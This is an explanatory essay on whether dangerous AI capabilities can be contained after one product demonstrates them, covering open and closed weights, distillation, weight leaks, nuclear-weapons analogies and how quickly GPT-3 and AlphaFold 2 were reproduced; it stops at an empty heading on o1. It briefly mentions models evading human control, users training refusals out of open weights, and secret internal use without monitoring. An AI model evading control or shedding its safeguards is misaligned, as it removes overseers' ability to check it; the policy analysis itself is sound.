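# Can dangerous AI capabilities be kept from spreading once a commercial product has shown they are possible?

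## What is being argued about when people ask whether AI capabilities can be contained?

General-purpose AI models learn from very large collections of text, code and images, and can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about laboratory biology. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, called frontier models, and sell access to them. Some of these models' skills are as useful to an attacker as to an engineer or a scientist. The argument is about whether anyone can stop such a skill from spreading once one company has put a model that has it on the market. Policy writers call that spread proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control.

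### Models, weights and products

A frontier model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples, and for a leading model the first stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The result is a set of numbers that can be copied, and a copy works as well as the original. Running the model still takes good hardware, but far less than training it did. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to make one, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart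 and colleagues, 2023) pointed out.

Customers usually buy a product built around a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. Some protections against misuse, such as a filter that blocks requests for malware, are in the software around the model. Others are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) notes in its definitions that one model can underlie many products with quite different risks.

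Developers also choose how much of the model to hand over. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests. Some providers also let customers adjust a model through the API without giving them the weights. A model offered only this way is called closed. Anybody can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, run it on private machines and alter it. People often call these models open source, but most of their developers keep the training code and data private.

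Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and they let researchers with little money study the model or adapt it to a language that the big companies neglect. But a company that keeps the weights and hosts the model itself can watch for abuse, ban a user, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), stresses that a developer who releases the weights loses these options permanently. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not replace these controls, since a user who has the weights can often train the refusals out again.

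### What makes a capability dangerous

There is no agreed definition of a dangerous AI capability. Anderljung and colleagues give four examples: a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, has offensive cyber skills that could cause catastrophe, mass-produces personally tailored disinformation, or evades human control. Arguments about spread focus most often on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are rather different cases.

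Dangerous cyberattack capabilities have fairly precise definitions. In its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for severe risks, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to sell the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

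Independent testers use staged attacks, such as AISI's "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, so the test measures skill at intrusion more than the chance of success against a company that is actively defending itself.

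The biological evidence is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, and people usually learn such troubleshooting only through laboratory work. Early trials of whether AI helps novices with weapons-related work found little or no effect. A later trial, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially compared with internet access alone. All of this evidence comes from harmless stand-in tasks, because treaties and security laws obstruct research on actual weapons. An attacker would also still have to obtain materials and make the procedures work in a laboratory, whereas someone with working malware already has most of what an attack requires. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the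 models would help a novice, which is weaker evidence than showing that they would.

Both cases involve skills that defenders want. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Mozilla's Firefox browser team, given access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Withholding a dangerous capability therefore has disadvantages, including for the people the restriction is meant to protect.

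### The two claims

People who expect competitors to copy a new AI capability argue that a company selling a new kind of product shows every competitor that it works and that customers will pay for it. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and *Is the cat out of the bag?*, an essay on who knows how to build very powerful AI, describes AI techniques as "typically simple and easy once discovered". An article in Lawfare observes that once one laboratory has developed a system, a handful of others can often match it within months. If that is right, restraint by the first company mainly affects when a capability becomes common.

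The opposing claim rests on the fact that customers of a hosted service never receive the model. *Structured access* (2022) described developers allowing only "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems, so that people can use the safe capabilities without gaining the dangerous ones. Developers have to restrict what users do and prevent them from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners. In May 2026, Anthropic also argued that tighter chip controls and action against the copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories. Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain commercially from both measures, so its argument needs checking.

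These positions are less opposed than they sound, because one is about a capability, whoever develops it, and the other is about a particular company's model. A provider could guard its own servers perfectly while a rival built an equally capable model and published the weights. And a capability that will be widespread in three years may still be available to very few people today.

### Four things that can spread

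The word "capability" causes some of the confusion because it covers several things that spread separately: the knowledge that something can be done, the method of doing it, the outputs of a model that does it, and that model's weights.

The knowledge that a capability is possible spreads most easily, even without a product. OpenAI published its assessment of Astra the day after reaching it, when no customer could use the model. Competitors who read the announcement learned that further work on software agents and cybersecurity was producing results, but nothing about how to build such a system. Once the knowledge that something is possible is public, no provider can take it back, and a company that openly sells a product can't keep it secret.

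The method consists of the network's design, the data and the training procedure. Much of it has long been public. Most leading models use the same basic design, the transformer, and Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that many of the most capable models relied on simple algorithms and freely available data. Companies can keep their newer refinements secret for a while. Anyone who knows the method still needs the chips, engineers and money to use it.

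Every hosted AI service is built to provide outputs, the answers its model gives. An output can do direct harm if, for example, a user obtains a working exploit and passes it on, but this doesn't spread the ability to write new exploits. That ability can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have used as few as 1,000 such examples to fine-tune highly capable models. Distillation can't directly push the frontier forward because it needs an existing model to learn from. Just Security also cautions that outsiders find it hard to measure how much any one copying campaign gains.

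Copying a model's weights transfers the whole capability at once. Weights can get out because the developer releases them, someone authorised to hold them passes them on, or a thief takes them. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though they add that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Once copies are circulating, websites can take down the ones they host, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the rest.

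Hosting a model protects its weights and limits its outputs, but it leaves the method partly exposed and does nothing to contain the knowledge that the capability is possible. How well hosting prevents "proliferation" depends on how the term is defined. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), defines it as spread through free access, leaks or theft, and by that definition a company with good security has largely solved the problem. Anderljung and colleagues also count reproduction, where another developer trains a model of at least equal performance, which the first company's security does not prevent.

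### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Another distinction concerns what a policy is trying to hold back. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the observation that the cost of training the world's best model rises each year, while the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. As a result, more and more actors can reproduce a given dangerous capability, with less and less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the "access effect".

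A frontier target is an aim that concerns whichever models are currently best. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing, or to keep a foreign rival behind, can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, even as the frontier moves. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Toner places misuse in this second category because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, even if better ones have since appeared, and that model keeps getting cheaper. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

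The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails here. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. That has not happened, so inspectors can still concentrate on a few facilities.

Toner considers an objection in a footnote: the frontier may matter after all, because defenders with the best model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner accepts this in part, and it has some force in cybersecurity, where the skill that finds a flaw also helps to repair it. But a repair protects only those who install it, and a lead in AI does not by itself create a stockpile of vaccines. The "fixed" level of capability also depends on the defences it has to overcome. If power companies become harder to hack, a model that was once good enough to hack them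 no longer is.

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months at the frontier of AI development. Even if that goal is met, today's most dangerous capabilities could still become widely available.

### Permanently, for a time, or for some people

The last ambiguous word is "prevent", which can mean denying a capability permanently. Toner considers a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang an unusually clear argument for permanent denial. They propose tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models open to catastrophic misuse, and building in safeguards that make models less helpful to attackers. To keep a fixed level of ability from spreading, such a regime would have to monitor more and more people using increasingly ordinary computers, and Toner expects it to be ineffective and damaging to freedom.

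Delay is a more modest aim, and far more people support it. Toner favours it as a way to lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period in which society can prepare for a capability before it becomes widely available. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, criticises export controls and bans on open-weight models but accepts that export controls can at best gain time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, an economic model from the research organisation RAND, similarly concludes that measures that raise the cost of acquiring a capability delay its spread for a limited time and may never contain it permanently. The delay may be short, since AISI put the lag between closed and open-weight models at 4 to 7 months for cyber skills in mid-2026. Toner adds that many advocates of nonproliferation seem in public to argue for something permanent but, when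 pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two. She blames that mismatch for much of the bitterness in the debate.

The remaining meaning of containment is denying a capability to some actors but not others, which Anthropic tried to do when it gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. Whether this works depends on who is being denied. An identity check on a hosted service may stop a lone amateur but barely hinder an intelligence agency with money and false papers. Chip controls may hamper a laboratory that needs hundreds of thousands of processors to train a frontier model, but they are useless, as Toner says, for stopping someone from stacking eight of them in a basement.

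## Why would one working product make the next one easier to build?

A company that sets out to match an AI system already on sale knows that such a system can work and that people will pay for it, which the first developer could not know in advance. Seeing that something works changes what others attempt. This demonstration effect is the main reason to expect a dangerous capability to spread even if its first developer guards the model perfectly.

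### How a demonstration changes the decision to try

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a general idea an "idea hazard" if spreading it creates a risk, even without a detailed specification. For example, the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that merely showing that such a thing is possible can make it more likely that someone will try to replicate it and succeed.

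Once a product is on sale, investors can see that customers pay for it. Capital and staff become easier for rivals to find, because a manager asking for a budget can point to a competitor's revenue. Rivals can also see roughly what kind of system the product is, so they can drop approaches that would lead to a different kind. And they need not take their own early failures as a sign that the goal is out of reach.

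A simple inequality describes the decision. A rival that wants to make a profit should try when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success as the rival judges it, V is the value of succeeding and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose that V is $1 billion and C is $200 million. If p is 0.1, the attempt is worth $100 million on average, half of what it costs, and the rival stays out. If p rises to 0.8, the attempt is worth $800 million, for an expected gain of $600 million. The break-even point is C divided by V, here 0.2.

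The rival's p can rise from 0.1 to 0.8 with no change in its skill, because p is the chance that the product is possible multiplied by the chance that this company could build it if so. A competent company might put these at 0.125 and 0.8, which gives 0.1. Once a competitor's product works, the first number becomes 1 and p becomes 0.8. A weak company with only a 0.15 chance of building a feasible product goes from about 0.02 to 0.15, which is still below break-even. A demonstration therefore mostly brings in rivals that were already skilled enough but doubted the product was possible.

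The first success can also change V and C. The first company may have taken the best customers, which lowers V for everyone else. But even if V halves to $500 million, an attempt with a 0.8 chance of success is worth twice its cost. C falls to the extent that a rival can skip dead ends. But somebody else's success doesn't make chips and electricity cheaper, and may make them more expensive if it starts a rush to buy them. If the hardware alone costs $2 billion, a $1 billion prize isn't worth pursuing even if success is certain. The cost of reaching a known level of capability falls over the years, but mostly for reasons other than the demonstration.

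The inequality leaves out some practical factors. A rival has to raise all of C before it earns anything, and a small company may turn down a project with a good expected return if failure would ruin it. A government may value a capability for security rather than revenue, and so may try to build it even when the chance of success is much lower.

### The atomic bomb

A group of scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb made much the same argument in the autumn of 1945. In a statement printed in Time magazine, they wrote that the greatest secret was "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully". They thought the US government had given away the most essential remaining secret, which approach to follow, in its official history of the project. They expected other countries to have bombs in two to five years.

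According to the Nuclear Museum, that history, the Smyth Report, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The physicist Henry Smyth described how the project had produced two explosive materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, and explained the principle of the simpler "gun" bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. He left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which a shell of ordinary explosives squeezes a plutonium core.

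*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), is the fullest study of what later nuclear programmes gained from knowing that a bomb could be built. A chapter they wrote together in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives a longer account. Before 1945 the Soviet government doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify resources on the American scale. After Hiroshima it turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme, though fear of the West was also a motive. In France many people thought only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain's successful test in 1952 weakened that belief. The French government committed itself to a bomb project two years later. Knowing what had worked also reduced the work needed. The Americans had pursued uranium and plutonium in parallel, but the Soviet team knew that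 both had worked and could safely concentrate on plutonium first.

In 1964, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether newcomers could design a nuclear bomb without classified information (National Security Archive, 2025). It gave the task to three young physicists, who communicated with their supervisors only in writing so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. After about three person-years, they had an implosion design detailed enough for a machine shop to make. One of them later recalled being told that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

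The physicists believed they had two advantages over the wartime designers: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage helped. The participants also weren't typical, since they ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and had the laboratory's computers. They produced only a design, and published physics would have done little to reduce the cost of making the plutonium. Their imaginary country would have needed a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff.

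MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that even turning a design into a weapon was harder than it looked. Much of the skill needed was tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Americans designed the bomb, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

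The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and by its leader's account still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid the same labour. They could not stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the programmes:

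| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb | Main design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 | Diagram and description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 | None known |
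| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 | Shredded but legible Soviet notes |

All the later countries took longer than the first to build an atomic bomb, which seems to count against the claim that a demonstration makes copying easy. But each country also had to build an industry to produce the explosive material, with different budgets and degrees of urgency, and MacKenzie concedes that the dates cannot show how long the design alone would have taken. They also don't show how long these countries would have needed, or whether they would have tried, if nobody had built one before them.

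The hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion, is a better comparison because every country in the table already had an atomic bomb when it took this step. Three of the four followers were faster than the United States. Serious doubts about whether their early designs could work were part of what slowed the American designers, while designers in the other countries never had to wonder whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Tacit knowledge may also matter less at this stage, since the weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were more confident that written knowledge was enough.

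The historian Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that missing skills slow a weapons programme but don't stop it. Dennis cites Livermore, whose first two bomb tests failed although its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge. But Livermore was trying new materials, not copying a proven design, so its failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Pakistan is a stronger example because, according to American officials, it received a tested design from China and still took several years to master implosion.

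Tacit skills also become easier to acquire over time. Dennis points to PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now done by a machine that staff can learn to use. AI developers can likewise download training software that others have written and tested. A stolen copy of a model's weights, by contrast, needs none of the years of work that the Soviet team's diagram did.

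### What imitation costs in ordinary industries

Atomic bombs are an extreme case, but economists have measured the cost of copying more ordinary products. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) examined 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. It compared the innovator's costs with the costs of imitating the product legally. Both covered everything from the first applied research to the product's introduction, including factories, equipment and the start of marketing. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firm.

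Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* later reported that imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation on average and took about 70% as long. The cost ratio was below 40% or above 90% for about half of the products, and for one product in seven imitation was no cheaper than innovation. This was often because the innovator had know-how from experience with related products that did not appear in its patents. The bomb programmes met much the same obstacle.

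In the worked example, a discount of that size would reduce C from $200 million to $130 million and the break-even chance of success from 0.2 to 0.13. A rival that still put its chances at 0.1 would stay out, so in this example the change of belief has a larger effect than the saving on research.

Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%. Two of the unpatented products would have been cheaper to imitate if they had been patented, because their makers would have had to disclose information they were keeping secret.

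That last finding is relevant to closed models, whose developers also rely on secrecy. A competitor can buy a new drug and analyse its composition, but a customer of a hosted model sees only its answers. This might make imitation cost more than Mansfield's average. But many AI methods are public and engineers often change employers, which might lower the cost. The 1981 figures come from major firms in four manufacturing industries, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

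### Rivals who were already close, and rivals who cannot pay

Quick imitation does not prove that the demonstration caused it. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025), Steven Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, describes the announcement of a powerful model as a leading indicator that similar ones are close behind. He reasons that developers understand the method well and that capabilities grow fairly reliably with more data and chips. Both would be true even if the first company had announced nothing. Adler also notes that another company may already have an equally capable, unannounced model.

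A recent case supports this objection. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Neither company had publicly demonstrated the discovery to the other. The evidence is imperfect because both companies knew in general terms what recent models could do, and they have not published exact dates. Still, it suggests that the leading laboratories often need no encouragement from each other, because each already estimates that its p is well above break-even. The demonstration effect probably matters more for the companies and governments just behind them, as it did for the French government in the 1950s.

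A different objection is that knowledge flows to the leader as well as from it. Anson Ho, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, discusses this in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Ho accepts that AI may have "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough persuades others to put effort into reproducing it, and cites the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as examples. But the large laboratories also read the academic literature, can study open-weight models, and gain researchers as well as lose them. If a new technique makes everyone's computing power equally more productive, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power can still do only a tenth as much with it.

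Ho adds that a company copying a new method still has much of the work to do. Even if it understood the method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which Ho takes as a sign that borrowed knowledge does not remove the need for research. Some of those experiments may test the companies' own ideas, however, and would then reveal less about how much work copying takes.

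Ho's argument is persuasive about who will lead, which is the essay's question. It is less persuasive about whether followers will reach a fixed level of capability. If the leader learns as much from its followers as they learn from it, the gap between them may never close, but the followers still advance towards that level.

Cost is a firmer limit. An amateur or a terrorist cell that learns what a new frontier model can do comes no closer to affording the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop one. A demonstration usually adds only a few developers, which are companies and governments. But each of them might publish its model's weights or fail to protect them, and a single release or leak would make the model available to everyone who could not pay to train one.

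### Models that nobody can buy

Announcing a model without selling it, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, may still encourage rivals. No atomic bombs were for sale when other countries followed the United States in building them, but news of the explosions was enough to change their plans. For a government interested in security, an announcement can raise p almost as much as a sale would.

Commercial rivals learn less from a model that is announced but not released than from a working product. They cannot test the model, study its outputs or train on them. They also have no evidence that customers will pay for it, and may suspect the developer of exaggerating.

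How much rivals can learn from an announcement depends on its details. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government on what to disclose about the cryptography flaws and when, and their statement named no affected algorithm. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) adds that they are also withholding the exact timelines of discovery. Timelines would have helped a rival judge how hard the task was, which is the kind of lesson later bomb programmes drew from earlier ones.

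Even so, the statement narrows the search for the weaknesses. A capable reader learns that they lie in the underlying mathematics rather than in faulty software, and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist attack by quantum computers, do not share them. The companies could hardly have left this out, since they wanted the owners of vulnerable systems to move to those standards. They also noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", which suggests they expect others to find the same weaknesses.

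In another case, Anthropic treated facts about work it doesn't sell as useful to competitors. The evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't check whether the redacted facts would have helped anyone. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so competitors could learn the general picture but not the redacted details.

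If a developer never mentions a model, the model can't show outsiders that such a thing is possible while the secret lasts. Ho lists gossip and job changes among the ways knowledge leaves a laboratory, so the secret may not last long. The developer also gives up sales revenue, although it can still use the model for its own research. Adler warns that a company might use a model this way in secret, perhaps without serious monitoring. Rivals who are already close to building a similar model would do so anyway, and the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids would have had no warning.

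## How quickly were GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's o1 reproduced?

The histories of three AI systems give some idea of how long rivals take to match something they have seen working. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind unveiled its protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 late that year, and OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The developers disclosed different amounts about their methods, and some of the systems cost far more to copy than others.

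### GPT-3

GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it. With a few examples in the prompt, it could translate, answer questions or write simple code. It had 175 billion weights, or parameters. OpenAI described the design and training settings in a paper but did not release the weights, and soon began to offer the model through an API.

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study from late 2022, Ben Cottier traced the development of nine such models, including GPT-3. The first model better than GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher, which finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until a year later, so the lag between the public announcements was 19 months.

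Deliberately copying GPT-3 took longer. Cottier counts a model as a replication if its developer trains it from scratch with the same design and it scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Meta was the first to meet that standard, with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta reproduced GPT-3. Meta's engineers took most of their settings from OpenAI's paper and trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. At several points the model's prediction errors rose sharply, and the engineers had to return to an earlier saved copy and resume training with smaller adjustments at each step.

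Meta's model, OPT, roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of the language tests and did worse on three. When the prompt included worked examples, OPT's average score was somewhat lower than GPT-3's. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two companies ran the tests, because on one test Meta could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even with OpenAI's own model.

Meta gave the full-size model only to researchers who applied for it, so OPT-175B was not strictly open-weight. BLOOM was the first model of this class that anyone could download. An international research collaboration called BigScience trained it on a French public supercomputer, and it was available by July 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3. Cottier rated BLOOM as similar to GPT-3, and was 90% confident that no clearly better model was available for immediate download in mid-November 2022.

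Reproducing GPT-3 cost much less than developing it. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million, and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, with an interval of $1.5 million to $2.3 million. Experiments and failed runs bring the totals to roughly $49 million and $6 million. OpenAI's core team had about 25 people and Meta's had 11. By the best guesses, OPT-175B's final run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, but the intervals also allow for nearly half as much.

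Energy use gives a rough check that does not depend on assumptions about prices. *BLOOM* (2022) lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, 324 for OPT and 433 for BLOOM, a three- to fourfold reduction for models of about the same size. Much of the saving came from newer chips. The A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the chip OpenAI had used, and that improvement did not depend on OpenAI making GPT-3 public.

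### What sped the copying up, and what held it back

Cottier concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but lacked the insight that it would be so useful and that making language models larger would improve them so predictably. A demonstration should have the most effect on rivals in this position. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that the company had already started scaling up its language models, and that GPT-3 gave the effort an organisational push.

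For almost everyone else, the main obstacle was getting access to computing power, followed by finding people who knew how to train very large models. Data cost far less, and most of the technical ideas were public. Money could partly make up for a lack of skill. Only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a computing budget of about $2 million, because they wasted little and had their own hardware. Cottier estimates that with about $10 million, four people with two years' relevant experience between them could have succeeded, because the budget would have covered their mistakes.

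Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that made copying easier or more likely, followed by donated computing power and free software for training large models. The publicity came mostly from the product. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their eventual peak for about six weeks after the paper appeared, then shot up in July 2020, when early API customers posted examples of the model writing working code. Specialists at rival laboratories could have learned what they needed from the paper, but managers and investors were more likely to notice the examples.

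Engineers also gained practical know-how from the free software. Nvidia's Megatron-LM helps them split a model that is too large for one chip across many. Meta used parts of it for OPT, then released its own code and a logbook of what went wrong during training and how the team responded. Much of this is the kind of knowledge that the bomb designers of the 1940s could get only by doing the work. Cottier calls the process a "diffusion cascade", in which tools, datasets, smaller models and published details spread first and make the closed model easier to rebuild, even though its weights never leave the company.

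Developers can slow reproduction by publishing later. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays slowed other developers significantly but doesn't estimate by how much. A four-month delay can hardly have set followers back more than four months, and it set them back less if some were already working on similar models.

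Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier work on how performance grows with scale, someone else would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. It suggests that publishing neither would have delayed others somewhat, but probably not by years.

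### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

A group of volunteers called EleutherAI also tried to copy GPT-3. According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, the group formed in July 2020 to build a public version of the model. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, who organised the work on the chat platform Discord.

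EleutherAI soon ran short of computing power. Google lent the group some of its AI chips for free, but the group concluded that even these could not train a model like GPT-3 in under two years, VentureBeat reported. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, then offered to supply chips because it wanted an open model that its customers could use. In return, EleutherAI promised to publish the weights and thank CoreWeave "very loudly", and no money changed hands. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the new cluster for months.

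The group released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, in February 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group could not feasibly search for the best training settings at full scale, so it took the values OpenAI had published for a smaller and a larger model and chose a learning rate in between. The group built its code on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar free tool from Microsoft. The method was not a major obstacle, but the group had only 96 chips for training.

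A rough calculation shows what that meant. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of a word, that the model reads. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and read about 300 billion tokens, so it needed

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

EleutherAI's 96 chips each performed 117 trillion operations a second, so they would have needed about 325 days of uninterrupted running to train a model of GPT-3's size. Meta's 992 chips each performed up to 147 trillion operations a second and could in principle do the same work in 25 days.

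GPT-NeoX-20B, the smaller model, performed worse than the largest GPT-3. EleutherAI (2022) reported that it averaged 49.3% on seven standard language tests, compared with 54.0% for GPT-3. On multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 29.0% and GPT-3 scored 33.4%.

The volunteers did not go on to build a larger model. Several leading members left for paid jobs, and the group found it hard to keep people who could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year with the skills they were learning. EleutherAI recalls that by the end of 2022 the largest public model was as big as GPT-3. This made the group's original goal less urgent, and it turned to studying models instead of racing to build them.

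### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In late 2020 it far outperformed its competitors at CASP14, a contest in which research groups predict structures that the organisers have not yet made public. DeepMind outlined how the system worked but did not immediately publish the full method.

Academics led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington set out to build a system like AlphaFold 2 and published RoseTTAFold on 15 July 2021. According to Epoch AI's Anson Ho, they knew only part of how AlphaFold 2 worked. They knew that it compared a protein with related sequences and predicted its structure directly from them. They also knew that it used attention, a technique that lets a network weigh the relations between different parts of its input, and that its final component treated a rotated protein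 as the same protein. They did not know the exact architecture, what errors the training penalised or which training techniques DeepMind had invented.

Within seven months, academics came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 with a network called RoseTTAFold. From a published chart, Ho reads scores of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2 on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. The academics trained their network for four weeks on 64 chips. Ho estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half of what AlphaFold 2 needed. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the run would have cost about $130,000, not counting salaries and earlier experiments.

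DeepMind published its full method on the day RoseTTAFold appeared, so nobody can tell how much longer the academics would have needed to close the remaining gap unaided, or whether they could have closed it. The team was also unusually well prepared, since Baker's laboratory had worked on protein structure for decades. A laboratory new to the field might have made little of the outline this team worked from.

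### OpenAI's o1

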